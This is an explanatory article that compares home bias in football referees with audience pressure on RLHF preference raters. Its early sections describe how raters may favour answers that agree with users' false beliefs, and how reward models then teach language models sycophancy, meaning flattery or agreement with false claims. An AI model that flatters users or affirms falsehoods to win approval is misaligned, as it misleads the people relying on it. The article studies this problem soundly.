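# Audience pressure on human feedback raters and its effect on learned sycophancy

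## What do human feedback raters do, and who is their audience?

Human feedback raters read answers from an AI language model and record which one they prefer. Some are paid, and others are ordinary users who click on the better of two replies. Each choice is called a preference label. Developers train models on large collections of these labels, so a tendency among raters can later affect how a system behaves with many other people. One such behaviour is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when the situation calls for correction or qualification.

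Football referees tend to favour the home team, and the tendency appears to depend partly on the crowd. Some human feedback raters also work in view of other people, but researchers have hardly tested directly whether these raters favour what their audience likes, or whether models then learn to produce it. Researchers know a fair amount about referees, and something about how people rate things in general and about the preference labels themselves, but a finding in one of these areas does not settle the others.

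### How a choice between two answers trains a model

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in an enormous body of writing. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) calls the result a document generator. Further training turns it into an assistant, and the best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps.

First, raters compare answers. The classic account is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt by preference.

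Second, a separate model, called the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts it until the answers raters preferred tend to get the higher numbers.

Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the language model moves from its starting point.

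In the third step, a reward model rates the answers instead of people. OpenAI trained the reward model on contractors' rankings of answers to some 33,000 prompts, then used it to score answers to about 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. Combined with training the model to imitate example answers written by contractors, this procedure produced a small model whose answers raters preferred to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

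Training has since moved from that single pipeline to recipes with many stages, which rely heavily on rewards from automatic checks, according to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026). Some methods skip the reward model and train directly on the labels. Human preferences may still play a part. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning but doesn't break it down by source. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for the latest models, it is unknown how much of this data comes from people and how much from AI judges. Programs can check sums and code more easily than they can check whether a reply to a worried user should have been franker, so a bias among raters would presumably matter most for judgments like the latter.

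### One comparison, followed through

Suppose a user writes that hair and fingernails keep growing after death, and asks for a comment. A rater reads two answers and picks one. The first agrees, and fluently explains that the cells at the root of the nail live on long after the heart stops. The second disagrees, and explains that the skin dries out and shrinks back, which exposes more of the nail and makes it look longer.

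The false belief is one of 266 that Sharma, Tong and colleagues compiled for this kind of experiment in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Crowdworkers compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the false belief to a correction that gave reasons. Five people judged each pair, and they could not look anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that an AI model rated as more likely to be true. A mixed pair is a comparison like this one, between an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and one that corrects it.

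The label records which answer the rater preferred on this prompt, but not why. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may be wrong. If raters choose the agreeing answer here and in enough similar pairs, the reward model will tend to score agreement higher, and the third step can then carry that tendency over to topics that no rater saw.

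Raters may also miss the error altogether. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work, even though these are among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

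### Agreement with a claim, flattery of a person

In everyday English, sycophancy implies a motive. The dictionary entries in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) mostly describe insincere praise of powerful people in the hope of getting something from them. Researchers who study language models mostly set motive aside and examine the model's reply.

Agreement alone does not make a reply sycophantic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, count only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, since a model should affirm true claims and respect real preferences. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise does not count warmth, politeness or empathy as sycophantic in themselves. Under its definition, a reply with no factual errors can still be sycophantic if affirming the user has replaced independent judgement.

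*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates two different failures that share the name. The first is agreeing with a false claim, as when a user says that 18 − 12 = 5 and the model goes along with it, although it answers 6 when asked neutrally. The second is unearned validation, as when the model tells that user how clever they are, whether or not it corrects the sum. Unearned validation is also common in feedback on people's own work. Sharma and colleagues found that five AI assistants commented more positively on the same poems, arguments and solutions to maths problems when the user claimed to like or to have written them.

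Flattery and agreement need not occur together in the fingernail case. The answer that corrects the user might open by admiring their curiosity, while the one that agrees might be curt. A rater who likes a friendly tone is therefore not necessarily rewarding falsehood, and a study that counts only agreement with false beliefs will not detect a preference for flattery.

### Whose approval a rater can sense

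A judge's immediate audience is the people or systems whose approval the judge can sense while judging. It need not include the people the judgement is meant to serve. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds three roles for raters in the technical literature. Raters may stand in for the designers and choose as the designers would. They may supply evidence, either about the facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold some authority of their own, as representatives of the public. These roles describe the purpose the ratings serve and don't determine the rater's immediate audience. A rater could speak for the whole public even if only a quality checker at a data firm ever inspects the work.

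The most obvious audience for a rater is the user who wrote the prompt. In author-coupled labelling, that user is also the rater. Bai and colleagues, for example, had crowdworkers type a message, read two replies, pick the better one and continue the conversation. Visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, likewise vote on answers in their own chats. ChatGPT has also shown users two replies and asked which they prefer. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes that such choices go into a future reward model, while Lambert notes that some applications use them only to compare models. InstructGPT relied mostly on independent labelling, in which someone other than the prompt's author rates the answers. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what an absent customer had wanted, and the contractors could not see where the answer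 would be used.

In a live chat, the rater's audience may include the model itself, which has just replied, perhaps warmly, and will soon reply again. This makes rating more like having a conversation than marking exam papers, though it is an open question whether raters feel any pressure to be nice to the model.

The audience with real power over paid raters is their employer. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the datasets for the most popular models, and he asks how the workplace shapes what they produce. *Safe RLHF* (2023) describes one such workplace, a data firm that started with about 200 candidates and kept 70 after an assessment. Each finished batch of labels went to the firm's quality-control team and then to the researchers. OpenAI selected its contractors partly by how often they agreed with its researchers on a test task, and answered their questions in a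 shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences they collected from these contractors were influenced by the instructions, by who gave them, and by the fact that this was a paid job.

Some employers don't inspect raters' choices. Bai and colleagues instead spot-checked their workers' writing, because they assumed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge well. They invited the workers they liked to a channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. Workers therefore had good reason to write something interesting but little reason to worry about any particular choice. When the researchers later compared labels, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

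Other raters become an audience when a rater's work is judged against their choices. Coyne describes two common checks on annotators, which measure their agreement with "gold" labels from the designers and their agreement with each other. Raters who know about these checks have a reason to guess what the designers would say in the first case and what their colleagues will say in the second. Colleagues' answers are not easy to guess, since OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

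The public is the most remote of these audiences. Instructions can make raters think about the public, for instance by having them judge whether most people would find an answer offensive, but raters get no reaction from it.

### Three routes to an agreeing label

The rater in the fingernail case might pick the answer that agrees with the user because they already believe that nails grow after death, or because the fluent wrong answer has just persuaded them. This is self-agreement, a preference for answers that match the rater's own belief. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that self-agreement makes author-coupled labelling the arrangement that produces more sycophancy, because a user who holds a misconception then grades the correction.

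A second rater knows that nails do not grow, but finds the agreeing answer kinder and wants to spare the user embarrassment. Shapira and colleagues also describe raters who favour the supportive, face-saving reply without sharing the user's belief.

A third rater also knows better and has no particular feelings about the user, but picks the agreeing answer because somebody who can see the choice seems likely to approve of it, perhaps a supervisor who keeps praising supportive replies. Only this is audience pressure in the strict sense. It should fade if the rater knows that nobody will ever see the label or trace it back, whereas self-agreement and kindness towards a stranger would remain.

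Existing preference labels do not show which of the three routes is at work, because they do not record raters' reasons. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's views was one of the better predictors of which answer won in Anthropic's data, and any of the three routes could produce that pattern. Author-coupled labelling makes the routes harder to tell apart, because a user who votes for an answer that flatters their own opinion looks like a rater pleasing the user, even though no second person need be involved. Paid workers add another complication, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe Anthropic's crowdworkers as playing a simulated user role, and people in that role may not believe what they type.

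Following instructions is also different from responding to an audience. OpenAI asked raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed the training guidance might therefore favour an agreeable answer even if nobody was checking. An audience can also push raters towards correcting the user. If the quality checker has a gold label stating that nails do not grow, a nervous rater is safer choosing the answer that corrects the user.

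### Referees and raters side by side

| Football | Preference labelling | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Referee | Rater | A referee decides in public and within seconds; a rater usually sits at a screen and can reread. |
| Crowd | Immediate audience: the user, a reviewer, other raters | Most raters face no crowd and hear no noise. |
| Home team | The user, whose belief the agreeing answer backs | A user who rates answers to their own prompt is home team and referee at once. |
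| Rule book | Labelling instructions | Instructions may leave a word like "helpful" for the rater to define. |

The comparison between a home crowd and a rater's reviewer is the weakest of these. A home crowd reacts at once, and its preference is obvious. A reviewer at a data firm checks a batch after the rater has finished it, and the rater has to guess which answer the reviewer would favour. Raters' looser rules may partly offset this difference, since a judge with more discretion has more room to favour one side. Bai and colleagues, for example, largely let their crowdworkers decide by intuition what counted as helpful.

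## Do larger crowds move referees further?

A referee shows home bias when their decisions favour the home team more than the play explains. Fouls and cards are poor measures of this bias because a crowd may also change how the players behave. Economists have therefore concentrated on how much time is added after the 90 minutes, which the referee decides.

Referees add this time, called injury time or stoppage time, to make up for injuries, substitutions, time-wasting and other delays. The rules list the delays that count but leave the exact amount of added time to the referee. A referee who wishes to please the home crowd can do so simply by adding less time when the home team leads by one goal and more when it trails by one.

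### Injury time in the Spanish league

*Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) examined 750 Spanish league matches. Referees added 29% less time than average when the home team led by one goal after 90 minutes and 35% more when it trailed by one, a difference of 1.88 minutes.

Giving every losing side a last chance would not by itself produce the gap, since a trailing away team would benefit as much as a trailing home team. Referees also showed no bias when a favour would have made little difference, either at the end of the first half, with 45 minutes still to play, or when two goals separated the teams.

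Away teams might also waste more time than home teams when protecting a lead, in which case a fair referee would add more time when the home team trails. The first-half check cannot rule this out, because teams have less reason to run down the clock before the interval. Newer data make it unlikely. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Békés, Borza and Fleck, 2024) used a timed record of every pass, foul and throw-in to estimate how long the ball had been out of play. It covers 6,667 matches with a one-goal margin, from ten seasons of the top leagues in England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Referees added about 12 seconds more when the home team was losing than when it was winning, and the difference rose to 13 seconds after adjusting for lost time and other differences between the matches.

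That is still far less than 113 seconds. In a 2023 draft of their paper, Békés and colleagues suggest that Spanish referees may have faced less oversight in the 1990s. They also cite an estimate of 20 seconds for German matches between 1992 and 2004, which makes the Spanish figure look unusual even for its time.

The Spanish matches came from two seasons, 1994/95 and 1998/99. Between those seasons, the league raised the value of a win from two points to three, so a home team that conceded a late equaliser lost two points instead of one. Garicano and colleagues found that referees' bias changed as one would expect if they were responding to how much the home side had at stake. Other things may also have changed in those four years, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison between scorelines.

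### Who was in the stadium

The bias also grew with attendance, by about 20% for each standard deviation (a measure of how far attendance typically strays from its average). Applied to the average gap, that would be about 23 seconds. The bias was weaker when many away supporters attended, but the evidence for this is indirect because the researchers took an unusually full ground as a sign that many visitors had come. They concluded that referees wanted to satisfy the crowd.

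Larger crowds do not always have a larger effect. *Effects of crowd size on referee decisions*, a study of first yellow cards in 857 matches of England's FA Cup, found that home players became less likely to receive one as crowds grew, but the trend weakened for the largest crowds. Earlier work by Nevill and colleagues similarly found that home advantage in English football was greatest in the second tier, although the Premier League drew much larger crowds. Both results depend partly on how the players behaved, so they are less direct evidence about referees than injury time is.

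Referees also differ in how susceptible they are to social pressure. In *Favouritism, social pressure, and gender*, Spilker, Deutscher and colleagues (2025) compared male and female referees' decisions on added time and found that women, especially young women, were more susceptible.

### The same tackles, with and without sound

In a stadium, a loud crowd comes with a big occasion and often a strong home team, but a laboratory experiment can vary the noise alone. Nevill, Balmer and Williams (2002), in *The influence of crowd noise and experience upon refereeing decisions in football*, recruited 40 qualified referees from a club in Staffordshire and showed them 47 incidents from a Premier League match between Liverpool, the home team, and Leicester City. They randomly assigned 22 referees to watch with the crowd audible and 18 to watch in silence. The tape stopped after each incident, just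 before the match referee's decision became visible, and the referees had six seconds to write down their own decisions.

| Average number of calls per referee, out of 47 | With crowd noise | In silence |
|---|---|---|
| Foul by a home player | 12.5 | 14.8 |
| Foul by an away player | 9.9 | 9.3 |
| No foul | 17.2 | 19.2 |
| Uncertain | 7.4 | 3.7 |

Referees who heard the crowd called 15.5% fewer fouls against Liverpool. They called only slightly more against Leicester, a difference that could easily be chance. The most striking change was that "uncertain" answers doubled. Nevill and colleagues point out that a referee who is unsure during a live match would let play continue, so hesitation over home players' tackles would help the home team.

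The group ranged from newly qualified referees to one with 43 years of experience, and the effect of the noise did not appear to depend on how long a referee had served.

The result for home fouls is statistically fragile, however, because the test value of 3.875 was just above the conventional threshold of 3.84. The rise in uncertainty was far beyond chance. All 47 incidents came from one match, so the results may partly reflect that match's teams and tackles. The experiment also does not show which group judged better. The 40 referees were not unanimous on any incident, and although those who heard the noise came close to the match referee's decisions, he had heard the crowd too.

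### Displeasure or information

Crowd noise could sway a referee in two ways. The referee may see a foul clearly but avoid calling it because thousands of people will boo. Or the referee may be unsure what happened and take the crowd's roar as evidence of a foul.

Unkelbach and Memmert (2010), in *Crowd noise as a cue in referee decisions*, argue for the information account. They propose that crowds tend to be louder when there is something to punish, so a referee who listens to them is using a valid clue. But most of the crowd supports the home team. It roars when a visitor brings down a home player and is much quieter when a home player brings down a visitor, so a referee who treats the noise as impartial evidence will favour the home side without meaning to.

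They supported this with an analysis of real matches and an experiment. According to a summary by the journal's publisher, Human Kinetics (2010), referees perceived an offence as worse when the crowd reacted more loudly. Denser crowds and crowds closer to the field had more influence.

The account may also explain why crowds seem to affect some decisions more than others. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Picazo-Tadeo and colleagues suggest that referees call fouls almost automatically, too fast for the crowd to influence them, but then have a moment to decide how serious the foul was, and by then they have heard the crowd's reaction.

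Fear of the crowd doesn't easily explain why recorded noise affects referees, since the people on Nevill's tape could not have booed anyone in the room. Nevill and colleagues still think it plausible that the noise triggers the familiar stress of making a bad call, and that referees cope by avoiding unpopular calls. This would explain why the noise reduced fouls against the home team without adding many against the visitors, Leicester. If referees had simply taken every roar as a sign of a foul, they should have penalized Leicester more.

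Measuring stress would not necessarily show whether referees care what the crowd thinks, since they could also be anxious because accurate decisions are harder to make. Balmer, Nevill and colleagues (2007) expected this second kind of anxiety when they set out to test, in *Influence of crowd noise on soccer refereeing consistency in soccer*, whether the bias goes with greater anxiety and arousal.

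Referees' decisions about injury time are harder to explain as a use of information from the crowd. A referee can learn from whistling in the stands that the home supporters want the match to end, but almost nothing about how much time substitutions took. The desire to please is a better explanation, though it need not be conscious. The referees appeared to believe that their decisions were objective, according to Chicago Booth's *Are You Blind, Ref?*, an article about Prendergast's research. Referees may well use noise as evidence when they judge a tackle and also respond to it as pressure when they decide how much time to add.

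A rater who sees that a user thanked the model warmly might hesitate to mark the answer down, or might take the thanks as a sign that the answer was good. Making raters anonymous would help only with the hesitation. Experiments on how referees judge tackles cannot show whether raters do either.

### The crowd or the host club

The home crowd is only one of the parties that want the home team to win. Referees often spend the whole match day on the host club's premises, where its staff look after them and sometimes give them presents. Famous players also confront them over decisions. Békés and colleagues argue that earlier studies mistook the club's influence for the crowd's, because successful clubs tend to have both more influence and larger crowds.

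When Békés and colleagues reran the 2005 analysis on their own data, the bias still rose with attendance, but the share of seats filled no longer had a statistically significant effect. They dispute what the attendance pattern means. The home team, the league, the season and the popularity of the visitors predicted about 75% of the variation in the share of seats filled, so comparing fuller grounds with emptier ones largely means comparing different clubs and fixtures.

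A German finding has the same weakness. Referees in Germany showed less bias in stadiums where a running track separates the field from the stands. Distance from the crowd may explain this, but none of the country's top six teams played in such a stadium, so the difference may only reflect that the clubs with tracks were less powerful.

To separate the crowd's influence from the club's, Békés and colleagues studied pandemic matches played without spectators, at which clubs still hosted the referees. They estimate that the bias fell by 1 second, with a standard error of about 5, so the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of 11 seconds to a rise of 9. The whole bias of nearly 14 seconds is therefore unlikely to have vanished with the crowd, but half of it could have without the study detecting it. The researchers write that they can rule out crowd size as the driver, but their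 estimate is too imprecise to support that claim. *Referee Bias in Football*, which also uses ball-in-play time and matches without spectators, reaches the opposite conclusion, that referees favour home teams only when fans are present.

The evidence that the host club itself affects referees' bias comes from league position. Referees gave hosts that finished in the top six a benefit of 23 seconds, compared with 11 for other hosts. The estimated benefit was 14 seconds between equally ranked teams, about 30 when the top team hosted the bottom one, and roughly zero when the bottom team hosted the top one.

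Hospitality alone does not explain these figures, since a weak club also hosts the referee but gained nothing when a strong club visited. The pattern looks more like a modest home benefit combined with a favour to the more powerful club wherever it plays. Either hospitality or a crowd could account for the home benefit. Békés and colleagues mention the press as a possible reason for the favour to powerful clubs, since a mistake that hurts a top team may receive massive coverage while one that hurts a small team goes unnoticed.

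The researchers did not observe any of these pressures directly and used league position as a proxy for all of them. The comparison between strong and weak clubs also includes many matches with spectators, so it cannot fully separate the effect of a club's power from that of a large crowd. The researchers also tested whether referees help big clubs to advance their own careers. More biased referees were no more likely to get matches in the European club competitions, where those clubs play.

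If the club matters as much as Békés and colleagues think, removing the supporters would leave much of the bias in place. Similarly, hiding the user from a rater would achieve little if the rater was mainly trying to satisfy a supervisor who likes agreeable answers. But a user and a supervisor may want different answers, which should make their effects easier to separate than those of a home club and its supporters, who both want the home team to win.

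### Added time at the World Cup and the Euros

Most matches at an international tournament have no home team. Butler, Butler and Singleton (2025), in *Objective Calls Under the Spotlight*, used television broadcasts to time the added minutes in all 115 matches of the 2022 World Cup and Euro 2024. They compared the two halves of each match, reasoning that the same referee should apply the same rules at the end of each half.

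Referees added an average of 181 seconds to first halves and 380 to second halves. Second halves have far more substitutions, and more goals and yellow cards, but adjusting for such events still left 86 seconds of the difference unexplained, and about 120 in the researchers' fullest model. The researchers attribute this excess to social pressure, which they expect to peak as the result becomes final. They also acknowledge that referees may prolong matches because they enjoy the worldwide attention.

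None of this tests the effect of crowd size. The study has no measure of noise or attendance, and much the same crowd watches both halves. The researchers assumed, but did not measure, that pressure was higher at the end. They also counted stoppages without timing each one, so referees may have added some of the unexplained seconds to make up for longer delays late in a match.

The University of Stirling's announcement of the findings, *Football referees add unexplained additional time*, emphasizes close matches, but the underlying result is narrower. At the World Cup, a close score went with more added time in the second half relative to the first, mainly because referees had cut close first halves short. Butler and colleagues found no reliable link between the margin at 90 minutes and the added time that followed. At the Euros, they found no clear difference between the halves in how a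 close score related to added time.

They did find that, with the same number of stoppages, referees added about 90 seconds more per half at the World Cup than at the Euros. Before the World Cup, FIFA, which runs it, had told referees to make up lost time in full. If even a third of the difference came from that instruction, its effect was more than twice the average home bias that Békés and colleagues measured in the European leagues.

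## What changed when the stadiums were empty?

Comparing matches with different attendances cannot fully separate the crowd's influence from the club's. A closed-door match, played without spectators, comes closer to removing only the crowd, because the home team still plays on its own pitch, the visitors still travel and the club still hosts the referee. If home bias disappears when the supporters are absent, the supporters are the most likely cause of the bias, provided nothing else important changed at the same time.

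### Matches closed before the pandemic

After hooligan violence in early February 2007, the Italian government required football grounds to meet new security rules. Clubs whose grounds did not meet them had to play at home without spectators, according to Harvard's *Social pressure and biased refereeing in Italian soccer*. In *Behavior under social pressure*, Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2010) used these matches to study referees and concluded that spectator pressure had made them favour the home team.

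The study had only 21 closed matches, and accounts of its details differ. Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks (2007), in a draft of *Behavior under Social Pressure*, reported that spectators made referees much harsher on visiting players and much more lenient towards home players. Reade, Schreyer and Singleton (2022), in *Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias*, summarise the published version as finding that both teams received fewer yellow cards in the empty stadiums and that the gap between them narrowed.

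Reade and colleagues gathered a larger set of 160 closed matches, played between 2002 and March 2020 in Italian, French and European competitions. Authorities had typically shut out supporters as punishment for violence, racist abuse or corruption. Home teams won 36% of these matches, compared with 46% of more than 33,000 others.

That comparison is unfair, because a club with badly behaved supporters may be unusual in other ways, and the closed match may have been a bitter one in any case. The researchers therefore looked for matches with spectators between the same two teams, at the same ground, within two years. They found 183 such matches, with at least one for each of 97 closed matches. They also adjusted for team strength and the referee.

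Most of the apparent effect on results then disappeared. The home team's average margin fell by 0.13 goals without a crowd, with a standard error of 0.14, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect on yellow cards was clearer. (A yellow card is a caution, and two in one match get a player sent off.) Visiting teams received about 20% fewer of them in empty stadiums, while home teams received about as many as before. Visitors normally receive about a third of a card more per match than their hosts, and the drop was enough to close that gap.

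The gap in cards between the two teams is harder to estimate than the visitors' cards alone. It shifted by 0.35 cards in the main analysis, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level. When the researchers controlled for differences between fixtures, the shift was 0.23 cards and not statistically significant.

### The pandemic matches

Empty stadiums were unusual before 2020, so players and referees may have reacted to the novelty. The pandemic made them routine. In *Causal effects of an absent crowd on performances and refereeing decisions during Covid-19*, Bryson, Dolton and colleagues (2021) compared matches with and without spectators within the 2019/20 season, across 23 leagues in 17 countries. They found no sign that the effect faded as teams and referees got used to empty grounds.

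Two other large studies cover much the same period. *Home advantage during the COVID-19 pandemic* (McCarrick, Bilalić and colleagues, 2021) also stayed within one season and analysed 15 leagues in 11 countries. *How does spectator presence affect football?* (Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues, 2021) covered ten leagues and went back ten seasons.

In the table, a plus sign for fouls or cards means the balance between the teams shifted against the home team in empty stadiums. A minus sign for results means the home team's advantage fell. Figures are per match unless they are percentages, and a dash means no comparable estimate is available.

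| Study | Closed matches | Compared with | Fouls | Yellow cards | Red cards | Match results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pettersson-Lidbom and Priks | 21 | Italian matches with spectators, 2006/07 | Fewer against visitors | Gap narrowed | – | – |
| Reade and colleagues | 97 | 183 matches between the same teams at the same ground | No significant change | +0.35 (10% level) | – | −0.13 goals, not significant |
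| Bryson and colleagues | 1,498 | 4,983 matches in the same season | – | +0.32 | 0.02 fewer for visitors | Home wins −2.6 percentage points, not significant |
| McCarrick and colleagues | 1,329 | 3,515 matches in the same season | More against home teams | Far fewer for visitors | Smaller shift, none after allowing for attacking play | −0.17 points, −0.14 goals, significant |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 1,006 | 36,882 matches over ten seasons | +0.59 | +0.45 | +0.03 | −0.15 points, −0.11 goals, neither quite significant |

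The samples in the last three rows share many of the same matches from the summer of 2020, so they don't independently confirm each other. The older closed matches are separate evidence, and they point to a shift of similar size, about one yellow card every three matches.

The effect also varied by country. In Bryson and colleagues' raw figures, the balance of yellow cards shifted against home teams by about half a card in Germany and Spain and a third of a card in England and Italy, but barely at all in Greece and Serbia. In six countries that later admitted small crowds, they found no clear effect of closed doors on visitors' cards. They suggest that referees there may have felt little pressure even before the closures, because crowds were usually small.

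### Fewer cards for visitors or more for hosts?

Researchers agree more about the gap between home and away teams' cards than about which team's cards changed. Reade and colleagues found that the whole change came from visitors' cards. Leitner and Richlan (2021), in *No Fans–No Pressure*, studied 1,286 matches in eight countries and found almost the opposite. Yellow cards for fouls rose by about 26% for home teams and only 3% for visitors, according to Science News' *‘Ghost games’ spotlight the psychological effect fans have on referees*.

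The choice of comparison explains at least some of this. Within the 2019/20 season, Bryson and colleagues found 0.22 fewer cards for visitors and 0.10 more for home teams. When they added four earlier seasons and adjusted for the time of year, most of the change was in the home teams' cards, which rose by 0.22, while visitors' cards fell by a non-significant 0.11. In both comparisons, the gap between home and visiting teams shifted by about a third of a card.

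The gap between the home and away teams' totals is a more trustworthy measure than either total, because anything that makes referees stricter or more lenient with everybody, such as new instructions from a league, changes both totals without changing the gap. But the gap cannot show whether crowds make referees punish visitors more or hosts less. In the laboratory experiment by Nevill and colleagues, crowd noise mainly made referees more lenient toward the hosts.

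### Why results changed less than cards

Home teams still had an advantage in empty stadiums. CIES Football Observatory's *What about the home advantage after the COVID-19 pandemic?* covers 63 leagues, in which home wins fell from 44.3% of matches to 42.2%. The share fell in 41 of the leagues.

Results varied widely between leagues. Almeida and Leite (2021) examined five leagues in *Professional football in times of COVID-19*. According to *The cauldron has cooled down*, a systematic review of pandemic studies, they found that home advantage disappeared in Germany's Bundesliga, held steady in Spain and increased in Italy's Serie A. Some of this variation is probably chance, because each league played only about a hundred closed matches that summer.

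McCarrick and colleagues are among those who found a significant fall in home advantage. Teams won 0.39 more points per match at home than away before the shutdown and 0.22 more afterwards, according to the University of Leeds' *How empty stadiums affected football during pandemic*. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated a fall of about a third using all ten seasons, but only a sixth using 2019/20 alone, and neither estimate was statistically significant.

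Wunderlich and colleagues' data averaged only 2.64 goals per match, so few that even a thousand matches give an imprecise estimate of home advantage. Betting odds are less noisy, so the researchers used them to calculate how many points gamblers and bookmakers expected each team to win. The expected home advantage dropped by a third just when the supporters disappeared. This shows what gamblers and bookmakers believed, and they may have overestimated the crowd's effect.

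Yellow cards may have little effect on the score, and red cards are rare. Home advantage also has other sources. Wunderlich and colleagues looked at 5,624 matches in a low amateur division in Germany, where hardly anyone watches. Home teams there had an advantage of 0.36 points per match, about the same as professional home teams had in empty stadiums. Familiarity with the pitch may contribute, but tiring journeys are an unlikely cause in a local league.

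So referees' behaviour could have changed a lot even if home advantage fell only slightly, and a large fall could have had other causes.

### Did the referees change, or the players?

If a home crowd spurs its team on so that the visitors defend more and make more desperate tackles, even a perfectly fair referee would show the visitors more cards. The gap in cards between the two teams would then close when there were no supporters in the stadium.

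Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *Are referees unfair to away teams?*, used the pandemic's changes in attendance at English Premier League matches to study the effect of crowds. They found that crowds affected the players but had no direct influence on referees. In their account, the home crowd makes the visitors play worse, and the visitors respond by playing more aggressively and so receive more cards.

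Play did change in empty stadiums. Home teams normally take about 2.4 more shots per match than visitors, and Wunderlich and colleagues estimate that this lead fell to 1.0 without spectators. The University of Leeds reports a similar drop in the McCarrick study, in which home teams took 1.3 fewer shots and won 0.7 fewer corners per match. Do these changes in play explain the change in cards?

One way to find out is to compare cards with fouls. Reade and colleagues had foul counts and a suitable comparison match for 35 of their closed matches. The number of fouls did not change significantly, but visitors received one fewer card for every 22 fouls. This suggests that referees treated similar fouls more leniently. But when the researchers used all 13,158 matches with foul counts instead of the closely matched ones, the difference between the teams in cards per foul did not change at all. They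 suspect that the larger group contains too many matches from different periods to be a good guide.

According to Bryson and colleagues, Endrich and Gesche found that referees in German matches without a crowd called about one more foul against the home team relative to the visitors. They also found that each foul generally led to about 0.1 yellow cards, so the extra foul would explain only a tenth of a card, but the yellow-card gap between home and visiting teams moved by almost half a card.

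But the foul count also depends on referees' decisions. If a referee ignores a trip by a home player, it appears in neither the fouls nor the cards, and a study that adjusts for fouls won't account for that favour. Foul counts also don't measure severity. Visiting players under pressure might commit the same number of fouls but worse ones, as the account by Choi and colleagues would suggest.

McCarrick and colleagues instead adjusted for how much each team attacked, measured by corners, shots and shots on target. The crowd's effect on fouls and yellow cards shrank but remained significant, while its effect on red cards disappeared. McCarrick goes further in the university's announcement, saying that fans' influence on referees "mostly disappears" once style of play is taken into account.

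This adjustment can also remove too much. A referee who overlooks a home team's fouls lets its attacks continue, and an away defender with a yellow card has to tackle more carefully. Both make the home team look more dominant. An analysis that attributes dominance entirely to the players would therefore count some of the referee's bias as their performance.

Changes in play probably explain part of the shift in cards, but the evidence from fouls makes it unlikely that they explain all of it. To settle this, independent judges would have to review the same tackles without knowing whether a crowd was present. Wunderlich and colleagues acknowledge they had no such objective assessment.

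Preference labels have a similar problem. If users write differently when they know somebody will read the conversation, the model's answers will change too, and the labels may shift even if raters judge as before.

### Other things that changed in 2020

Football changed in other ways when it returned to empty stadiums in the summer of 2020. Many leagues allowed five substitutions, and some added cooling breaks. Teams faced a crowded schedule after a long interruption. Reade and colleagues suggest that players may also have avoided close contact, and that referees may have become more protective of them.

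Bryson and colleagues reply that these arrangements differed between countries, and that the removal of crowds was the only change common to all of them. This answers the concern about substitutions better than the concern about the virus, which was also present in every country. Wunderlich and colleagues concede that their study has no real control group, because they knew of no comparable league that had kept its normal crowds.

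Comparisons that go back many seasons also need to account for an earlier decline in home advantage, which Wunderlich and colleagues estimate at about a tenth over the decade before the pandemic. Ignoring this decline would overstate the effect of empty stadiums.

The older closed matches are useful because the pandemic could not have affected them. However, those closures were mostly punishments for supporters' conduct, and such supporters may put unusual pressure on referees. The pandemic closed stadiums regardless of how anyone had behaved. Both sets of matches give an estimate of about a third of a yellow card, which makes it less likely that either the pandemic or the selection of clubs produced the result.

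The first pandemic studies also had to use the end of a season, when some teams had more home matches left or harder opponents than others. Sors, Grassi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators* by analysing all of 2020–21. Their 3,898 matches came from the top two divisions of five countries, and every team had a balanced set of home and away games. They too concluded that spectators contribute to both home advantage and referee bias.

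The evidence from Egypt is mixed. *A decade of violence and empty stadiums in Egypt* (Singleton, Reade and Schreyer, 2023) examines a league that shut supporters out after a riot killed 74 people in 2012, let some back in 2018 and shut them out again in 2020. The first closure reduced the home team's average margin by 0.41 goals, enough to turn a home advantage into a disadvantage. Neither the return of supporters nor the second closure had a significant effect on results.

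The gap in yellow cards did not change significantly on any of the three occasions. But Egyptian referees had shown no clear bias in cards before the riot, so there was little bias to remove. The samples were also small. Singleton and colleagues calculate that they could have detected a change in match results only if it was at least as large as the entire home advantage before the riot.

Another possible explanation they offer is the type of crowd. When supporters returned in 2018, only about 5,000 attended each match. They had given their personal details to the security services, and the most fervent fan groups had largely dissolved. Such a crowd may put much less pressure on a referee than the earlier crowds did.

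### Offside flags in the Bundesliga

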